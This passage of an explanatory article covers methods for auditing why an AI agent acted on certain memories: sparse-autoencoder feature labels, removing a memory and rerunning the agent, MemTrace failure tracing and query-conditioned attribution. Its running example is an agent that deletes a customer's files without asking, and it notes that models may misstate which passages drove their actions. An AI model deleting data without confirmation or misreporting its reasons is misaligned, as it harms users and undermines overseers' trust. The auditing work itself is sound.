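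Embeddings help with queries that BM25 fails on, but those queries remain hard. Park and colleagues use a measure called MRR@10, which gives a search 1 point if the right passage comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on down to 1/10 for tenth place, and 0 if it ranks lower. SimLM, an encoder, averages 0.411 on all the queries and 0.185 on the 988 that BM25 failed on.

### Rewriting an embedding as labeled features

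A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers also use such networks to study the inside of language models. The one in Park and colleagues' study has 32 times as many features as the embedding has numbers, which makes 24,576 for an embedding of 768. For any one text, nearly all the features are at zero. The network rebuilds the embedding from the rest as

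$$\hat{e}=b+\sum_i z_i d_i$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in this text, $d_i$ is a fixed list of numbers for that feature, and $b$ is a constant vector, the same for all texts. Training adjusts these lists until $\hat{e}$ is as close as possible to the original embedding. If the network has only a few dozen features to spend on each text, the hope is that each one will come to stand for something recognizable. Nobody chooses the features in advance. A language model looks at the passages in which a feature is strongest and writes a label for it.

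In Park and colleagues' example, the strongest feature for a passage about prices and incomes in the 1960s is labelled "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" and has a strength of 5.80. The next strongest, about income, has a strength of 1.62. An auditor with a list like this for each of A, B and the query could look for features that the query shares with A but not with B.

Shared features are only part of the score, however. Multiplying out a rebuilt query and a rebuilt entry gives

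$$\hat{q}\cdot\hat{e}=\sum_i\sum_j z_i(q)\,z_j(e)\,(d_i\cdot d_j)+\text{terms containing } b$$

Two different features can together raise or lower the score unless their lists $d_i$ are at right angles, in which case the pair drops out of the sum. The 24,576 lists can't all be at right angles to one another, because at most 768 lists of 768 numbers can be. An explanation that names only the shared features therefore leaves out the effect of pairs of different features.

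### What the 2024 study found

Kang and colleagues trained their autoencoder to preserve both the embeddings and the relations between queries and relevant passages. With 128 active features, the rebuilt embeddings had an average reciprocal rank of 0.346 on MS MARCO, compared with 0.361 for the originals. The drop was larger on other search collections, from 0.370 to 0.341. An autoencoder trained on web passages might also fit an agent's notes less well, because they are a different kind of text.

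Kang and colleagues could also influence the results. For a question about the main purpose of a university education, they strengthened a feature about jobs and salaries in the question's embedding. The number of job-related passages in the top five rose from two to three. They caution that the link between features and results is still correlational, and that changing a feature won't always have the desired effect.

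Explanations based on these labels can mislead. One passage reports what people paid their divorce lawyers. Its three strongest features concern costs, time and government, which fit the passage, but the fourth is labelled "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions". That feature seems to respond to both tennis courts and courts of law. An auditor who read only the labels might conclude that the passage was related to sport.

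### What the 2025 study found

Park and colleagues trained autoencoders on SimLM's embeddings of all 8.8 million passages and half a million queries, with an average of 32, 48, 64 or 128 active features. To test whether a feature stands for one thing, they took the nine passages in which it was strongest, added a random passage in which it was inactive, and had GPT-4.1 mini pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

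| Active features | Variation lost in rebuilding | MRR@10 (original: 0.411) | Odd passage found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19.0% | 0.328 | 85.9% |
| 48 | 16.4% | 0.338 | 82.9% |
| 64 | 14.6% | 0.347 | 80.8% |
| 128 | 10.7% | 0.371 | 76.4% |

The more features the network may use, the better it preserves the ranking and the harder the features are to interpret. Park and colleagues generated their labels from the version with 32 features, which did best at the odd-one-out test but lost a fifth of the search quality. The right passage was still in the first 1,000 results 96.4% of the time, compared with 98.6% originally, so most of the damage was to the order near the top. This is a problem for explaining an agent's memory, because only the top five or ten entries reach the prompt.

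They also tested the labels on people. In one task, annotators saw the labels and strengths for one passage and tried to find it among ten, succeeding for 94.3% of 600 passages. The nine wrong passages were random, though, so a general idea of the subject was probably enough. An auditor would more often have to tell apart two notes on the same subject, such as one that waives a confirmation and one that requires it. Those notes might well activate the same features.

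The other task was closer to explaining a ranking. Annotators saw a query, two passages and the labels for all three, and had to say which passage SimLM had ranked higher. They were right in 90% to 94% of cases, against 50% for guessing. One version of the task gives good evidence that the labels helped. In that version, SimLM's first 1,000 results included a passage that doesn't count as relevant and left out the relevant one. Annotators who just picked the better answer to the query would often have been wrong, but annotators were right 92.1% of the time. However, some passages that don't count as relevant may have been reasonable answers, and the main results include no group of annotators who worked without labels.

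In that version the two passages were on opposite sides of rank 1,000, but the operator has to explain a gap between first and second place. A difference of 0.06 could easily come from the part of the embedding that the features don't capture. He can check for this by ranking the entries by their rebuilt embeddings. If A still ranks above B, the labels may explain why, but if B ranks higher, they describe a different ranking from the one the agent used.

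Park and colleagues found that features active in many texts tend to be abstract and hard to interpret, so they gave these features less weight in the explanations they showed to annotators. This makes the explanations easier to read, but SimLM's actual scores include these features at full strength. Park and colleagues also expect their features to be incomplete and to depend on the training texts, as in other work on sparse autoencoders.

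An operator could replace its ranking with one that is easier to explain. Park and colleagues built a search method that treats features as BM25 treats words, adding up a contribution from each feature that the query and the passage share. With up to 65 features per passage, it scored 0.368 on MS MARCO, about 10% below SimLM's own ranking and twice BM25's 0.183. On the queries on which BM25 had failed, it scored 0.143. Each feature's contribution to a passage's score is exact, so the only doubtful part of the explanation is what the features mean. One feature that helped to match "womb" with "uterus" is labelled "Growth and development in various contexts", which is too vague to help an auditor much.

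### Removing a memory and running the agent again

A high score gets an entry into the prompt, but the language model may then ignore it. To find out whether A changed the action, the operator can take A out of the prompt and run the agent again, in a simulation where no files are really deleted. Since language models choose their words partly at random, he needs several runs of each version. Suppose the agent goes ahead without asking in 18 of 20 runs with A and 6 of 20 without it. The estimated effect is

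$$P(\text{doesn't ask}\mid A)-P(\text{doesn't ask}\mid\text{no }A)=0.9-0.3=0.6$$

with a margin of error of about 0.24. Liang and colleagues compared agents with and without their notes in the same way, which is why they could blame the notes for the increase in unsafe actions.

The result depends on how he removes the entry. If he deletes A from the store and repeats the search with k = 1, B takes A's place in the prompt. The agent will probably ask first, but partly because it received B. Removing A from the finished prompt isolates A's effect. For the customer with the missing invoices, leaving A in and adding B would be more useful, since that shows whether the omitted warning would have prevented the deletion.

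Removing one entry at a time can also miss a real cause. If a second note says that the user "doesn't want to be asked about drafts", the agent may go ahead without asking as long as it has either that note or A. Removing either one alone then changes nothing. To rule this out for ten entries, the operator would have to test all 1,024 combinations, or 20,480 runs at 20 runs each.

Other kinds of evidence take less work to collect, but they can't replace the experiment. According to Wang and colleagues, a program can directly log that it used a memory, but somebody has to infer whether a later step depended on it, for example by removing the memory and replaying the run. They consider an agent's own account of its reasons the weakest evidence. A model may cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a memory it never mentions.

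Correlations across many searches can also mislead. Suppose A's similarity score tends to be higher when the agent deletes something without asking. The high score and the deletion could both result from requests like "just delete the old drafts, no need to check", which resemble A and also tell the agent not to wait. In that case, removing A from those prompts would make no difference. A correlation with successful retrieval would be even weaker evidence about actions, because a search can return the right memory without the model using it.

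### Tracing a failure back to its source

If the agent acted without B's warning, the fault may have occurred before the search. The program may never have saved the warning, or a later update may have garbled it. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest faulty step that decided the outcome. They add code to a memory system so that it records every operation with its inputs and outputs, and they link these records into a graph. An auditor could use such a graph to follow the warning from the user's original message to the stored entry, through any updates, to the search and the final prompt.

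A language model starts from the question the system got wrong and from earlier messages that seem to contain the answer, and inspects the operations connected to them one by one. If an operation looks correct, the model moves on to whatever used its output.

Deng and colleagues tested this on 160 wrong answers from four systems, including Mem0. Human annotators had identified the faulty operation behind each one. Using GPT-5.4, MemTrace identified the right type of error in 54% of cases and the exact operation in 38%. A variant that searches the operations by their text found the exact operation in 46%, and a model that received the log as one long text found it in 19%. MemTrace used about 1.9 million tokens and four minutes per case. In a test on three of the systems, the share of faulty operations found rose to 58% when the model also received the messages containing the answer and a description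 of how the system works.

The diagnoses are useful to engineers even at this level of accuracy. When an automatic optimizer used them to decide which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite, Mem0's score on a test of long conversations rose from 59.1 to 66.7. Without them, the optimizer's changes reduced the score to 44.7. An engineer can benefit from a method that is right about the general pattern, but an operator who blames the wrong step for one customer's loss gives that customer a false explanation.

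MemTrace also needs the right answer to find the relevant messages. That may not be a problem after a disaster, when everyone agrees that the agent should have asked, but it is for an auditor who wants to check actions that nobody has complained about. MemTrace doesn't run the experiment that would prove its diagnosis, either. Deng and colleagues call a faulty step decisive if correcting it, with everything after it working perfectly, would have produced the right answer. They use this only as a definition, because replaying all the later steps would take too many resources and those steps might fail anyway, so the annotators had to judge what would have happened.

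### Asking about one aspect of an action

An action usually has more than one basis. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that cancels a reservation. An auditor might ask which policy governed the cancellation (a rule in the agent's instructions) or where the reservation number came from (a message from the customer). Liu and colleagues therefore let the auditor ask a question in ordinary language, and their method ranks the earlier steps for that question.

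Their method doesn't need access to the model that acted. A small open model reads the history and compares the real action with an alternative that lacks the detail in question, such as cancelling without that particular reservation number. The program measures how sensitive the small model's preference for the real action is to each word of the history, and gives each word the score

$$w_i=a_i\,e^{R_i/\tau}$$

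where $a_i$ is this sensitivity, $R_i$ is the word's similarity to the auditor's question, and $\tau$ controls how much the similarity counts. It then combines the scores of the words in each step. The full system uses three small models, and if they disagree about the top step, a language model chooses among their candidates.

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 questions about the basis of an action, the origin of its details, the spread of errors and unsafe behavior. Their system found the right source for 64.5% of the questions in its test, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model. They also tried removing each step in turn, using three small models. This took about 41 runs per question, while their method took three passes through the model. Removing steps put the right step first much less often than their method did with two of the models, but more often with the third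 (45% compared with 38%).

That comparison doesn't mean that removal is worse at finding causes, because the benchmark's correct answers are the steps where the relevant rule or detail first took effect in the visible history. If the customer gave her reservation number twice, removing the first mention might not change the action, but the benchmark would still count that mention as the source. Liu and colleagues say that their task is distinct from finding causes inside the acting model, and the sensitivities come from a different model than the one that acted.

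The method also ranks steps in a history, not entries in a store, so it can't point to a warning that the search left out. If the log showed that A was in the prompt, the operator could ask why the agent didn't confirm the deletion, and the method might well point to A. He would still have to remove A and rerun the agent to see whether it mattered, and the result would hold only for that model, prompt and request.
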